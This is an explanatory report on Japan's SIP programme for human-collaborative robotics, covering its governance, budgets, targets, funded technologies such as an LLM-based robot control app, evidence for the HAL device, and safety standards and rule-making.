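# Japan's national programme on human-collaborative robotics (SIP third phase)

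## How the programme was set up and who runs it (2022 to 2023)

Japan's Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) is a Cabinet Office scheme that pays for research too broad for any one ministry. Its third phase runs from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2027 (a Japanese fiscal year starts in April) and consists of 14 programmes, one of which concerns robots that work next to people in homes, care facilities, hospitals and offices. This programme funds universities, research institutes and companies to build the robots, and it also supports work on the rules, training and business arrangements that would be needed for their wider use. The roboticist Yoshiyuki Sankai directs it. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public agency, handles the calls for proposals and the contracts.

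The Cabinet Office's *人協調型ロボティクスの拡大に向けた基盤技術・ルールの整備 社会実装に向けた戦略及び研究開発計画* (12 June 2025), a strategy and research plan for human-collaborative robotics, describes the programme's design. Earlier editions with the same title are a draft of 26 January 2023, the plan of 16 March 2023 (the first not labelled a draft), and revisions of 29 June 2023 and 23 May 2024. The March 2023 plan left the director's and managers' names blank, and its management chapter reflected arrangements from a preliminary evaluation in December 2022.

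### Why robots in living spaces

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Cabinet Office body behind SIP, chose the 14 programmes by starting from the society it wanted, "Society 5.0", and working back to the research that might lead there. NEDO's *Overview* calls this method backcasting. Society 5.0 is the government's name for a society that joins digital and physical space so closely that the same systems support economic growth and address social problems.

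The programme was a response to Japan's ageing population. The Cabinet Office expected older people to make up 30% of the population by 2025, while the working-age share kept falling. Japan was already hiring foreign workers and expanding services, but officials worried about maintaining a steady supply of workers and covering wide areas. They also considered family carers, whose free time shrinks as relatives age or children are born.

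The Cabinet Office gave two reasons why the state should pay for robots. First, each ministry could deal with only part of the problem. Second, the economics were poor, because keeping older people independent is normally a task for government and the technology is so new that firms would have to create a market from nothing. The second reason is slightly at odds with the programme's other aim, which is for the projects to grow into self-sustaining businesses.

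The research has eight themes. Five cover fundamental technologies such as mobile bases, sensing and batteries, and the other three cover putting robots into care settings, buildings and daily use.

### What HCPS means

HCPS stands for "Human-Cyber-Physical Space". It is meant to combine data about a person, robots in the real world and a shared digital space in one system. Factories already link machines to digital models of those machines. HCPS adds data about the human body and mind, and applies the approach in places where people live.

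One example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries an older passenger through an apartment building. It navigates with a laser scanner and cameras, and must cope safely with steps and obstacles. Unlike an ordinary delivery robot, which would only navigate, it also has sensors that measure the passenger's vital signs and how their weight rests on the seat. The digital space builds a map from the robot's observations and sends it back to robots, and a person elsewhere can take over the controls when needed. The Cabinet Office's March 2023 requirements also call for a way to alert other systems, which could include a clinic's, when a reading looks abnormal.

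The programme's remote-control technology, called "master-remote", likewise sends the operator's movements, pulse, temperature and bioelectric signals along with the commands to a physical or virtual machine. From June 2023 the plan also describes the result as a "cybernic omniverse". "Cybernic" comes from cybernics, Sankai's term for technology that combines people, robots and information systems.

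In every edition, the Cabinet Office states that no other country had put forward a vision for HCPS technology as of January 2023. A review of foreign strategies and a set of patent surveys support the claim. The 2020 edition of the US robotics roadmap lists cyber-physical systems and human–robot collaboration among its research topics, but does not combine them into one field. European programmes under Horizon 2020 and Germany's Industry 4.0 concentrate on manufacturing. The Cabinet Office considers that Industry 5.0, which the European Commission announced in 2021, does too, although it includes collaborative and wearable robots. The patent surveys found rising numbers of applications for robots and for the metaverse, but very few that combined people, robots and digital space.

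The claim is partly true by definition, since HCPS is the programme's own label. The review supports a narrower claim that other governments had the elements, but officials found none that had combined them in a single programme for everyday living spaces. The Cabinet Office takes the low number of patents as a sign of an open field, but it could also mean that few others have wanted this combination. The June 2025 edition still dates the claim to January 2023, so it doesn't show what other countries have done since then.

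### Five use cases and their targets

The Cabinet Office specified five uses for the technology and set a figure for each. The figures are the same in the January, March and June 2023 texts, but several changed in later editions.

| Use case | 2023 | May 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of people who need care, or soon may, and help for carers | 30% more independence or freedom; 20% more free time | 30% more independence or freedom | 30% more independence or freedom |
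| Daily life at home | 20% more free time | 20% less time tied up in care, childcare and housework | At least 30% less time tied up |
| Carrying, cleaning and errands at work | 50% less human work | 30% less human work | 30% less working time, at test facilities |
| Inspection and manual tasks in buildings | 20% less human work | 20% less human work | 20% less human work, at test facilities |
| Help in disasters | 30% better evacuation success; more than 50% positive ratings in shelters | The same | The same, with evacuation measured at test facilities |

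The 2023 edition ranked life at home first. After talks with the team that supervises all of SIP, the 2024 edition put care and medicine first and ranked the rest in the order shown here. It also cut the workplace target from 50% to 30%.

The home target became far more ambitious for heavily burdened families under its new wording, while the workplace target became easier. For a carer with ten hours of duties a day and two hours free, 20% more free time is 24 minutes, whereas 20% less time tied up is two hours, and the 30% reduction in the 2025 edition is three. In 2025 the Cabinet Office also added health monitoring to the home use case, with a proposed target of at least three times as much continuous monitoring as at present, counted by the items measured and the time covered.

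Some targets are easier to check than others. Hours of cleaning or inspection can be counted before and after a robot arrives. The target of "30% more independence or freedom" has no unit or starting point, though the Cabinet Office links it to daily activities and quality of life, which clinicians have scales to measure. Since 2025, a good result at a test facility has been enough to meet three of the five targets, at least in part, which is easier than achieving the same saving across ordinary workplaces.

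The site targets have not changed since the first draft. The programme aims to have systems in real operation at 10 or more sites, some of them abroad, by around fiscal 2027. By about fiscal 2033, well after the funding ends, it aims to have grown into businesses at 30 or more sites in Japan and overseas. The definition of a site is less clear. The mission statement refers to starting actual operation, while several of the research themes refer to "evaluation fields" where teams can assess operation. A care home that hosts a trial would fit the second description more easily than the first.

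### Five scales of readiness

SIP also asks its programmes to rate themselves on five scales, so that a working machine is not counted as a success if it has no buyer, no legal footing or nobody trained to run it. The Governing Board, the council's body for SIP, defines the levels on each scale. The examples below come from how the plan and its research teams apply them.

| Scale | Fiscal 2025 target, and a typical step | Fiscal 2027 target, and a typical step |
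|---|---|---|
| Technology (TRL) | 3–4: a prototype works in a mock-up of the real setting | 6–7 or higher: a demonstration system goes through trials in real operation |
| Business (BRL) | 2–5: a team proposes and analyses a business model | 6–7 or higher: the team revises and extends the model |
| Rules and institutions (GRL) | 2–4: a team lists the laws and standards that affect its trial and proposes new ones if needed | 6 or higher: rules for introducing robots are in place |
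| Social acceptance (SRL) | 1–3: users and others affected understand the project and cooperate | 6 or higher: wider public acceptance has grown |
| Skilled people (HRL) | 1–4: a team works out which skills its core staff need | 6 or higher: a training body and certificates exist |

Some parts of the plan do not quite match. The mission statement sets a target of level 6 or higher for rules, acceptance and skills by the end of fiscal 2027, but the roadmap's target is 5 to 6. For acceptance, the roadmap gives level 1 to 3 for the first two years, and some themes have targets of 3 to 4 for fiscal 2025. One chapter exempts batteries and other components from separate technology and business ratings, but a later chapter includes technology targets for them.

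Fiscal 2025 serves as the checkpoint because it is the year of the stage gate, the review that decides which projects continue.

### The chain of command

SIP's third phase has three layers of management. At the top, the Governing Board chooses the programmes and their directors, divides the money between programmes and evaluates the results. Below it, the Program Director (PD) draws up the strategy, sets the targets of each research theme, splits the budget among the themes and deals with ministries, industry and other SIP programmes. NEDO, the third layer, runs the calls for proposals, contracts, budget control and peer review, and is also supposed to give the projects business support.

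Two sub-directors assist the PD. One, an adviser to the company IBLC, has overseen the programme's operation since April 2023 and deputises for the PD. The other, Hirohisa Hirukawa, an emeritus researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, joined in May 2023 to handle relations with ministries. A project manager at NEDO has run the research themes day to day since August 2023. The Cabinet Office's March 2023 plan allowed one person to be both project manager and sub-director, to keep communication with the PD easy. The corresponding passage of the 2025 edition omits this provision, and different people hold the posts.

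The PD also chairs the promotion committee, where the sub-directors meet NEDO, Cabinet Office staff and the ministries. The economy ministry covers robot policy and international standards, and oversees NEDO. The health ministry covers medical matters and support for older people, and the land ministry covers logistics, housing and buildings. The Forestry Agency was listed in 2023 but not in 2025. The fire agency and the education ministry may join if needed.

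A "promotion core" with no fixed membership sits beneath the committee. People join it as needed for a particular phase or issue, and they handle coordination that the PD's assistants cannot cover. The Cabinet Office says the core is meant to make full use of the PD's abilities. It also planned a council where officials and companies would discuss legal and practical obstacles, and an industry association to advance the field.

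### Who pays

Public money covers research in what SIP calls the cooperative domain, meaning work that competing firms can usefully share. Under the "matching fund" policy, participating companies should in principle bear 50% of the costs. Their contribution can be joint research, developing a business model, or hiring or training people. If the way a project will reach society makes matching difficult, officials decide case by case, according to the type and nature of the theme.

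In March 2023 the Cabinet Office left open which private spending would count and how to calculate it. It would consider both questions after the third phase began, once it had heard from companies. The June 2025 text still has the same passage, so the 50% is best read as a general policy, not as evidence that any given company paid half.

### Yoshiyuki Sankai and the rules on interests

Sankai is best known for HAL, a wearable device that picks up bioelectric signals from the wearer's body and assists the movement they intend. He is a professor at the University of Tsukuba, where he heads research at the Center for Cybernics Research and directs a centre for social engineering. He is also president and chief executive of CYBERDYNE, the company that makes HAL. The Cabinet Office lists these posts beside his name. His assistant as PD has been in office since May 2023. The assistant also works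 at CYBERDYNE, as an aide to the chief executive and as a researcher, and is a visiting researcher at the cybernics centre.

Some of the funded work has ties to these institutions. Hiroaki Kawamoto, a professor in Sankai's faculty at Tsukuba, leads two of the eight themes, which together received 150 million yen for fiscal 2024. In one of them, researchers analysed data from people using HAL and worked on a new version of the device. The staffing company Pasona, which leads the theme on introducing and maintaining robots, tried out HAL in care work, and CYBERDYNE helped it study the tasks of cleaners and carers.

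On paper, choosing contractors and directing research are separate jobs. NEDO runs the calls and signs the contracts, while the PD sets the themes' targets and budgets. The jobs overlap in the plan, which the PD is responsible for drawing up and which describes the kind of organisation each theme needs. The contractor for the theme on joining the basic technologies into one system, for example, must have a research record in all five of the theme's fields, including mobile robots and cybernic remote control.

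Under the plan's conflict-of-interest provision, the managing agency, NEDO, may run the programme in a way that benefits its own research, provided it takes such conflicts into account. It may carry out a research theme itself only if that theme entered the plan after deliberation by the Governing Board and a public comment period. The plan also provides for intellectual property committees, which decide whether teams patent, publish or keep secret their results, and step in when licence terms threaten to hold up the programme. The PD or a representative normally sits on these committees.

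## The technologies and their first results (December 2023 to mid-2025)

SIP's third phase opened in April 2023, but this programme's first contracts date from that December because the managing agency needed time to organise itself for the work. Two of the other 13 programmes had the same delay, according to slides the Cabinet Office published for a June 2025 Governing Board meeting. Seven consortia began in December 2023. Three followed in May 2024, including Pasona and a University of Tsukuba team working on perception, and Tokyu Construction joined in December 2024.

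The eleven consortia have ten lead organisations, since Tsukuba leads two.

| Theme | Lead organisations (partners in brackets) | Fiscal 2024 budget, million yen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joining the basic technologies into one system | University of Tsukuba | 100 |
| 2. Perception of people and surroundings | University of Tsukuba | 50 |
| 3. Mobile bases | Panasonic Holdings (Japan Quality Assurance Organization) | 107 |
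| 4. Components, mainly batteries, and safety rules | National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, AIST (Material Innovation Tsukuba, Panasonic Holdings) | 170 |
| 5. Phone apps and data links | Allm | 88 |
| 6. Complete systems for an ageing society | CYBERDYNE; Fujita Health University (Toyota, Sanyo Homes) | 398 |
| 7. Homes and buildings | SEC (Kawasaki Heavy Industries, AIST, Meijo University, Kibitech); HESTA Okura; Tokyu Construction (Tokyo City University) | 162 |
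| 8. Introduction, use and maintenance | Pasona Group | 50 |
| Total | | 1,125 |

More than a third of the money went to the sixth theme, which Sankai's company, CYBERDYNE, shares with Fujita Health University. The Cabinet Office's June 2025 plan does not show how the two divided the money.

Sankai considered the programme on schedule despite the delay. In material from December 2024, which the Cabinet Office published with the June 2025 slides, he estimated that the themes had reached roughly 50% to 100% of their targets for the fiscal year, with three months left. In November 2024, the programme rated its own technology at level 2 to 3 on the readiness scale, one level below its fiscal 2025 target, so most of the work described below is at an early stage.

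### Reading people and rooms

Kawamoto's team at Tsukuba is developing sensors that measure a person's condition without touching them. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, so a camera can detect the pulse. In fiscal 2024 the team built a prototype that points visible-light and infrared cameras at the face, and checked how accurately it measured breathing, blood flow, heart rate and blood oxygen. The Cabinet Office gives no error figures, so the prototype is hard to compare with an ordinary finger clip. A second prototype lets a person choose between options through changes in pupil size.

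The robot must also know where it is, and indoors it can't rely on GPS. One common solution is visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). The robot tracks how distinctive points in its camera images shift as it moves, and uses the shifts to work out a map and its own position. This works less well when somebody moves a chair, because the points on the chair no longer match the map. The Tsukuba team therefore added information about what each object is, so that the robot can give more weight to a wall than to a chair.

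As part of its perception work, the team also developed a way to extract an object's surface automatically by wrapping a virtual membrane around the points that a 3D sensor records, and built a simulator in which a robot can learn to reach its destination while people move around it. Trials of the Tsukuba systems in real conditions are due in fiscal 2026 and 2027.

### A mobile base that works in the rain

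Panasonic is building a wheeled base that can carry people or goods, indoors and out. Rain can disrupt an outdoor robot's sensors and get into its body, so Panasonic changed the sensing software and the structure of the machine. The base then drove stably in the rain. It also handled steps and similar obstacles in tests on public roads. The Cabinet Office considers it safer in rain than earlier technology, but publishes no distances or failure counts.

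Panasonic also developed a separate safety control unit with interfaces for connecting it to other equipment. Engineers tried it on three kinds of mobile base, including another maker's, and it met its specification. The unit may matter more than the base itself, because a small firm that can buy a tested safety unit doesn't have to design its own. It was still some way from certification, since Panasonic did not plan to finish a prototype of safety functions that follow international standards until fiscal 2025.

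### Robot hands and remote control

For hands and arms, the Tsukuba team combined image-based object recognition with control rules that use information about the person, and checked the result in a mock-up. Hiroaki Toyama, Kawamoto and Sankai described a related system in more detail in *Cybernic robot hand-arm that realizes cooperative work* (2024), a peer-reviewed paper whose abstract appears in the Cabinet Office slides. The robot is designed for people who have lost the use of one arm and works alongside the healthy one.

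The user can give commands by voice, by moving the healthy arm, or through faint bioelectrical signals from the paralysed arm. The system divides each task into phases. If the task were opening a jar, the phases might be reaching for it, gripping it, holding it while the healthy hand turns the lid, and letting go. As it works with the user, the system learns which signals mark the change from one phase to the next. It then carries out each phase by itself, but the user decides when to move on.

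In a pilot study, three patients used the system to complete tasks that they normally find difficult. Those who used signals from the paralysed arm came to feel that the robot was part of their body. The study shows that the idea can work, but three people are too few to show how often it would. Much of the development probably happened before the first contracts began, because the researchers submitted the paper less than seven months afterwards.

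The master-remote system was less advanced. By March 2025 the team had a hand-arm robot and a personal vehicle ready, and was still building a test machine to combine the parts. In June 2025 Sankai told the Governing Board that he wants specialists to use the system to grow cells for regenerative medicine, remotely operating robots in a sealed clean room so that nobody has to go in and risk contaminating the cells (Cabinet Office minutes, *ガバニングボード（第142回） 議事要旨*, 2025). He contrasted this with a robot that brings someone a cup, which he said would have no economic effect because housework is unpaid. The argument is surprising because daily life at home is among the main uses of the programme he heads.

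### From a remark to a moving robot

Allm, a medical software company in the DeNA group, developed an app that lets people control robots through ordinary conversation. For example, an older woman might tell the app that her daughter is coming and the hall floor is dusty. Speech recognition turns her words into text, and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, infers that she would like the floor cleaned, though she hasn't asked for this. The app then finds the matching command in the cleaning robot's programming interface (API) and sends it, and the robot sets off. The app replies to her aloud using speech synthesis. Someone must link the robot to the app beforehand.

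Allm confirmed that the app could direct several robots, including a cleaning robot from CYBERDYNE. Inferring a request from speech is the difficult step, because a remark about dust isn't always a request. The language model also has to determine when to act. The Cabinet Office reports that the commands became more stable during fiscal 2024, but doesn't give the model's error rate.

Allm ran its user tests earlier than planned, mainly with older people who had little experience of technology. They gave mostly favourable feedback on ease of use, response speed and the content of the answers. The results also differed from some of the team's assumptions, including one about how much people value vague, humanlike answers. The published summary does not include the number of participants or whether they valued such answers more or less than the team expected.

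Linking robots one by one would be tedious in a building with machines from many makers. AIST's theme included work on a common data connection. In May 2026, the Cabinet Office reported that by March the theme had produced a system for monitoring and operating several makers' robots from one application.

### A safer power source

Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire, which is a particular worry when a robot shares a lift with people. AIST and its partners are developing a lithium-ion capacitor, called G-LIC, as an alternative. One electrode takes up lithium, as in a battery, and the other holds charge on its surface, as in an ordinary capacitor. Lithium-ion capacitors charge quickly and last for many cycles but store less energy than batteries of the same size, so they suit robots that can stop often for a short charge.

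The standard small cell is 30 mm square. In fiscal 2024 the team reduced the area of the cell's package by 12% and connected seven cells in series to form a module that supplies the 24 volts a robot needs. It also designed a circuit board to manage the cells. The module performed as expected in charging and discharging tests.

The researchers tested the capacitor's safety by driving a nail through it, overcharging it and discharging it too far, which are standard ways to make a battery fail. It did not catch fire or become dangerous in any other way. This is encouraging, but the result applies only to the small cells. A larger cell, 100 mm square, was due to power a robot in a demonstration in October 2025. The team postponed the medium-sized cell by about half a year to make time for the larger one.

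The team also built a mobile robot and a charging station that can both send and receive power wirelessly. Cabinet Office slides from June 2025 list emergency electricity after a disaster as one possible use for the stored energy.

### Care robots and a "psychologist"

CYBERDYNE's job is to turn the basic technologies into complete systems. These systems cover mobile robots, robot arms, sensors, remote control and devices that improve physical function. The company is also working with SIP's smart mobility programme to monitor professional drivers for sudden illness, and completed a first trial in fiscal 2024. One of its vital-signs sensors was already certified as a medical device, and CYBERDYNE planned to start medical use in June 2025 and have a version for homes and robots by about August.

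Fujita Health University focuses on helping people live independently. Its team built a robotic wheelchair that also helps the user get in and out, and drove it in a living space. The team tested a simple robot with people, aiming to maintain or improve their finger function. It also estimated people's movements from silhouettes, which leave out faces and other personal details, and met its accuracy target for the year.

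As generative AI improved, the programme added a project to build a robot "psychologist" (心理士をつくる, "making a psychologist"), which belongs to CYBERDYNE's part of the sixth theme. The robot is for older people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, young children, and the relatives and care workers who look after others. It might offer carers a few words of appreciation. The Cabinet Office wants the robot's conversational model to listen first, then reply suitably and help the conversation along. The system would also use information that a human listener would not normally have, such as sensor readings and records of daily life.

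Sankai's reason for the project is that robots can now talk, and he doesn't want them to deal with people carelessly. The team asked for less money than it had planned because the first contract year was short. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in the slides that the budget would not be enough to complete the robot system, but the team intended to continue.

*Study on intervention effect of Wearable Cyborg HAL through narrative analysis* (2025), also peer-reviewed, is the published groundwork for the robot psychologist, though it didn't involve one. Shiori Ikemoto, Sankai and his assistant Takeru Sakurai interviewed nine HAL users, using counselling methods to draw out each person's story. They then measured how closely each person's associations resembled one another and grouped them in tree diagrams. The users described physical, mental and social improvements that reinforced each other.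 All nine were customers of CYBERDYNE's own HAL programme, all three researchers work for the company, and there was no comparison group. The study is a reasonable source of ideas about what a listening robot should pay attention to, but it can't show that HAL caused the improvements or that a machine could conduct such interviews.

### The 36% gain in walking speed

At the same board meeting, Sankai said that older people with walking problems had become 36% faster after about ten sessions with HAL. He also reported a 92% gain in a "locomotive" score, a measure of how well people move about. He did not name the study. CYBERDYNE's *Announcing the launch of a new service to prevent frailty* links almost the same figures, 36% and 93%, to a trial of 79 older people in Kanagawa Prefecture.

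*Exercises utilizing the Hybrid Assistive Limb lumbar type to prevent frailty*, a preprint by Saito, Nakamura and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in people aged 65 to 85 who walked slowly or had trouble moving about, but had no official certification for long-term care. Forty exercised in a version of HAL worn around the waist and hips. In ten 90-minute sessions over five weeks, they did squats, stood up and sat down, and walked on a treadmill and between parallel bars. The other 39 went on a waiting list and did no exercise programme. One person dropped out of each group.

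Keio University, which took part in the research, reports that the HAL group's walking speed rose by 36%, from 1.05 to 1.43 metres per second, while the control group's rose from 1.03 to 1.06. The HAL group therefore gained 0.35 metres per second more than the control group, or 33% of its own starting speed. This is a large effect, since Saito and colleagues count 0.10 metres per second as substantial. Grip strength and muscle mass did not change.

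The 92% figure is harder to interpret. The trial's movement questionnaire runs from 0 to 20, and a higher score means worse problems. Sankai's wording suggested that the scores nearly doubled, but they improved, so they must have fallen.

The trial's main weakness is that one group had ten supervised exercise sessions in HAL and the other had nothing, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the device from that of the exercise. Saito and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which 28 patients with heart failure practised standing up and sitting down, with or without HAL. Both groups improved in general physical performance and walking distance, but only the HAL group gained knee strength. Exercise alone may therefore account for a good part of the 36%.

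Staff at the centre that ran the programme also took the measurements, but nobody assessed a participant they had trained. The published version, *Efficacy of exercise with the hybrid assistive limb lumbar type* (Saito, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), scores 7 out of 10 in PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials. It lost three points for blinding because participants, therapists and assessors all knew who had used HAL.

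The trial also had commercial ties. Keio University (2024) describes it as joint research with Shonan Robocare Center, a company that offers HAL training, and one of the researchers worked there. The centre's head, Yoshihiro Yasunaga, is also a CYBERDYNE officer in charge of sales, according to the biography in Yasunaga (2025), *HALのMCI未病改善の可能性について*. The result may still be right, but these ties are a good reason to want an independent trial with exercise in both groups. A newer study, Yakabe, Yasunaga and colleagues (2026), *Effects of a Short-Term Interactive Biofeedback Therapy*, doesn't provide that comparison, because everyone in it used HAL.

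The 36% is not really a result of the SIP programme either, because Saito and colleagues registered the trial in November 2020, three years before the first SIP contracts. Miura, Koda and colleagues, including Sankai and Kawamoto, published a pilot of similar training in 2021, *Exercise training using hybrid assistive limb (HAL) lumbar type for locomotive syndrome*. SIP's own contribution to HAL in fiscal 2024 was a machine-learning analysis relating data from the device to improvements in walking, and work on a new version for people with bladder or bowel problems.

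### Where AI does the work

The programme's documents use the term "AI robot" throughout, and at the June 2025 meeting the education ministry's science adviser asked what it meant. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Sankai's first example was a robot that enters a room and works out its position without GPS by comparing what it sees with a stored map. He also mentioned recognising objects, so that a robot can fetch something from a particular room. The first example is a broad use of the term, as engineers have long solved positioning with geometry and statistics.

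Machine learning's role is clearest in Allm's app, where it handles both the speech and the inference. The planned psychologist is also based on it. The robot hand-arm learns when to change phase, but the user controls the timing.

Much of the rest is conventional engineering. In the HAL trial, a computer in the device used signals from electrodes on the waist to adjust the strength and timing of the motors at the hips. The battery board and Panasonic's safety unit likewise do jobs in which predictable behaviour matters more than learning. Allm's system combines a language model with conventional engineering through the robot's API, where the model can only choose among commands that the robot already has.

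Sankai expects computing needs to grow as robots collect more data. He told the board that the programme was using cloud services from Google and Amazon and a supercomputer that Tsukuba runs with the University of Tokyo. He thought devices near the user could do much of the processing for any one person.

### Lifts, doors and the first sites

The programme's C-Gatenet system connects robots with automatic doors and lifts so that delivery robots, for example, can move between floors. Sankai told the board that the system suits both old and new buildings, and that engineers had already built it into a lift's control unit and could run it.

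Tokyu Construction is doing similar work at its research institute. A robot must stay connected while it rides in a lift, so the company designed a wireless network for the inside of the lift car as well as the link to the lift's controls. It confirmed that the design complies with Japan's building law and finished testing the communications equipment. Installation was due in fiscal 2025. With Tokyo City University, the company is also preparing a detailed digital model of a new campus building, which robots could use to navigate.

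SEC, a software company, leads the other technical project for buildings. Its consortium made trial versions of software that predicts how people will move through a space and plans a robot's actions on a map that keeps changing. It also built an experimental cleaning robot. The partners interviewed managers of flats, offices and shops about their needs, and chose offices for the first trials because demand seemed strongest there.

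Robots were already in use in a few places, but most were existing products. HESTA Okura put Japanese-made reception and cleaning robots into a resort hotel in fiscal 2024. It had also surveyed the site with Panasonic, but they decided against installing Panasonic's robot because its functions did not suit the building. HAL was in regular use long before the programme, and in March 2024 CYBERDYNE counted 19 centres across Japan offering HAL training.

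Pasona interviewed users before and after its trials of HAL and CYBERDYNE's CL02 cleaning robot, and during the trials it watched them at work for changes they hadn't noticed themselves. From this it drew up ten points for anyone introducing a robot, including adjusting the machine to the site and making sure beforehand that people don't expect too much of it.

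## Safety rules, standards and public acceptance (2023 to 2026)

The "rules" in the programme's title are mainly what officials call introduction-promoting rules. These are laws, standards, guidelines or official recommendations that would make adopting robots easier or more common, such as a ministry's advice to use robot arms in care homes. They differ from safety rules, which limit what a robot may do, for example how hard its arm may press against someone.

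Regulations or industry custom require a person to do some routine building inspections, so even a very capable robot would save no work there until those requirements changed. In its June 2025 plan, the Cabinet Office notes that Japan already allows remote diagnosis and prescribing, and suggests that remote inspection may need a similar reform.

Insurance and liability are less developed. The programme aimed to have insurers join an industry association and help make robot services affordable until ministries were ready to act. In the plan's passage on data links, the Cabinet Office aims to clarify who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a robot hits someone while leaving a lift, the fault could lie with the robot, the lift, the network or a remote operator, and the plan has no scheme for deciding which.

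### Which ministries are involved

The programme can propose rules, but only ministries and lawmakers can make them binding. The Cabinet Office's summary, *「人協調型ロボティクスの拡大に向けた基盤技術・ルールの整備」推進委員会（第5回） 議事要旨* (2026), lists the offices that took part in the promotion committee's April 2026 meeting.

| Ministry or agency | Office | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Robot policy | The robot industry |
| Economy | International standards | Japan's part in writing standards |
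| Health | Medical device policy | Medical devices |
| Health | Efficiency and productivity in care work | Technology in care for older people |
| Land | Logistics policy | Deliveries |
| Land | Housing production | Homes |
| Land | Building planning | Other buildings |
| Fire agency (observer) | Technology strategy | Fire and disaster response |

The list omits some relevant authorities: the health ministry's labour safety officials, who would handle any rule on protecting care workers' backs; the police, who oversee road traffic law; and the commission that supervises the use of personal data. Sankai told the Governing Board that his team consults ministries day to day, so it may have spoken to these bodies separately.

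Outsiders cannot easily tell what the ministries think of the programme's ideas. The promotion committee's meetings are public in principle, but its rules of procedure allow the chair, Sankai, to close them. The May 2025 meeting was closed, and members conducted the April 2026 meeting in writing, using unpublished drafts.

### Three bodies for making rules

The programme planned an expert committee, an association and a council to work on rules. Only the committee is known to exist. AIST's team set it up with government offices as part of the theme that also covers batteries, and it met three times in fiscal 2024, as planned, to discuss safety and ways to encourage adoption. From fiscal 2025 the team was due to draft rules and pass them on through the association and council. A limited search up to December 2026 found no published minutes, membership list or draft.

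The second body, the council for officials and companies, was to hold separate talks for each theme. In June 2025 it still had only a provisional name, the "council on rules to promote the social implementation of human-collaborative robotics". The same search found no record that it had been set up.

The third is the industry association, which was meant to bring together robot companies, insurers, builders and existing trade bodies. It was also meant to promote common data connections, train people and help with rules and insurance. By 2023, the programme had set a deadline of fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, for launching the association. The search again found no record of a launch. The Cabinet Office's May 2026 summary of changes to the plan mentions neither the association nor the council, although a short summary could easily leave them out.

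Two working groups, one on data links and one on practical use, reported to the closed meeting in May 2025, so the lack of records doesn't prove that nothing happened. But a rule can only promote adoption if companies and care homes know about it, so unpublished drafts are of little use to them.

The Robot Friendly Facility Promotion Organization already does part of the work intended for the association. The economy ministry, property developers, robot users and firms that install robots created the organisation, which deals with links between robots and lifts or security doors. The SIP programme wants to extend this approach to homes and care facilities, and could do so through the existing organisation without waiting for a new one.

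### Who pays for work on rules

According to the Cabinet Office minutes of the Governing Board meeting on 12 June 2025, board member Mitsuishi noticed that Sankai's slides listed rules and public acceptance among the programme's five main concerns but placed them outside its two funded sub-programmes. He asked whether SIP would do this work at all.

Sankai replied that it would. The slides separated work that used SIP money from work that didn't, because the Cabinet Office's template had a box for each. Mitsuishi wasn't satisfied. He said that the themes closest to practical use would depend on rules and acceptance, and that this work must surely cost something.

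Sankai then agreed that he would like to use the budget for it. Running an association or council takes people's time, and for now his team was doing the work as volunteers, with ideas and help from NEDO and the Mitsubishi Research Institute. The board had approved the arrangement early on, and he thought it would be hard to change.

His answer leaves out the AIST committee, which belongs to a funded theme. The published budget doesn't list the committee separately from the battery research, so the committee's share could be very small. SEC, the software company working on robots for buildings, also had funded work on rules. It was due to review the laws and standards that affect its trials in fiscal 2025 and propose new ones if necessary. But the work of bringing companies and ministries together, which is probably the slowest part of changing a rule, lacked funding.

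### What the existing standards require

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is one of two international standards especially relevant to the programme's robots. It is for companies that make personal care robots, which include mobile robots that do tasks for people, robots that physically assist the wearer or user, and robots that carry people. The maker must identify the hazards, remove as many as possible through the design, add protection against the rest, and tell users about any remaining risk. For a robot that carries an older passenger, this could mean a low centre of gravity, a speed limit and a warning about steep slopes. The standard does not cover medical devices. ISO has since drafted a successor for service robots in general.

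ISO 31101, published in 2023, is for organisations, such as hotels and care homes, that use robots to provide services. They must have a safety management system that includes assessing the risks at their own site, assigning clear responsibilities, training staff, and responding to accidents and learning from them. Assessing each site matters because a cleaning robot that is safe in an empty corridor can be dangerous at the top of a staircase. The standard was developed from JIS Y 1001, a Japanese standard from 2019.

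All three standards are voluntary in Japan unless a law, customer or insurer requires them. The programme's teams can still build to them, as Panasonic intends to with its safety control unit.

Much of the newer work on standards is happening outside SIP. The Japan Robot Association planned to propose, by fiscal 2025, an international test method for soft robot covers that detect contact. The tests would measure how well a cover absorbs impact and how reliably it senses a person so that the robot can stop at once.

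In fiscal 2025, AISI Japan, the country's AI Safety Institute, published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI robots. Its robotics group considers collisions, the psychological harm a robot could cause by saying something inappropriate, and the danger of a robot steering people towards unsafe behaviour. The last two risks apply to the programme's planned robot "psychologist", which would talk to people with mild dementia and to young children.

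There is still no agreed list of hazards for such machines. AIST's *フィジカルAIの品質管理* (2026), a record of an informal group discussion held that August, gives the example of a robot that breaks a harmless plate into pieces with sharp edges. The group also noted that a robot can complete its task and still act unsafely, which a test of task success alone would miss. It suggested first deciding how much a robot can do safely, then building only within that range.

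### Should the standard be compulsory?

At the June 2025 meeting, Ohno, the economy ministry's science and technology adviser, argued for using standards to shape the market. He said that cheap robots were already spreading and that people bought them for their price, even though they could do less than the programme's machines. He worried that what had happened with drones would happen with robots. He suggested setting requirements that robots must meet to enter the market, and developing the rules together with Japanese industry.

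Sankai answered from his experience of helping to write the international standard for robots that assist people in daily life, and then working to make it usable in Japan. He didn't give its number, but the description fits ISO 13482. He regretted that Japan never made it compulsory, which left it as just one more standard. He said this was because small teams and companies would struggle to run a business if they also had to follow ISO procedures.

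He said that products from a neighbouring country, such as serving robots and security cameras, were coming in at prices Japanese makers couldn't match, regardless of the standards. He had bought some of the cameras, which cost between a few thousand and just over ten thousand yen, and found that their images passed through servers in that country before reaching the owner.

A compulsory standard would keep out robots that are cheap because they are unsafe, but a large foreign manufacturer could spread the cost of testing over thousands of machines, while a small Japanese firm might have to spread it over fifty. The rule could therefore hurt the firms it was supposed to help, unless the government paid for testing or applied the rule first to the riskiest uses, such as carrying people. The camera problem would need a separate rule on data security, because ISO 13482 covers physical safety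 and doesn't control where data goes.

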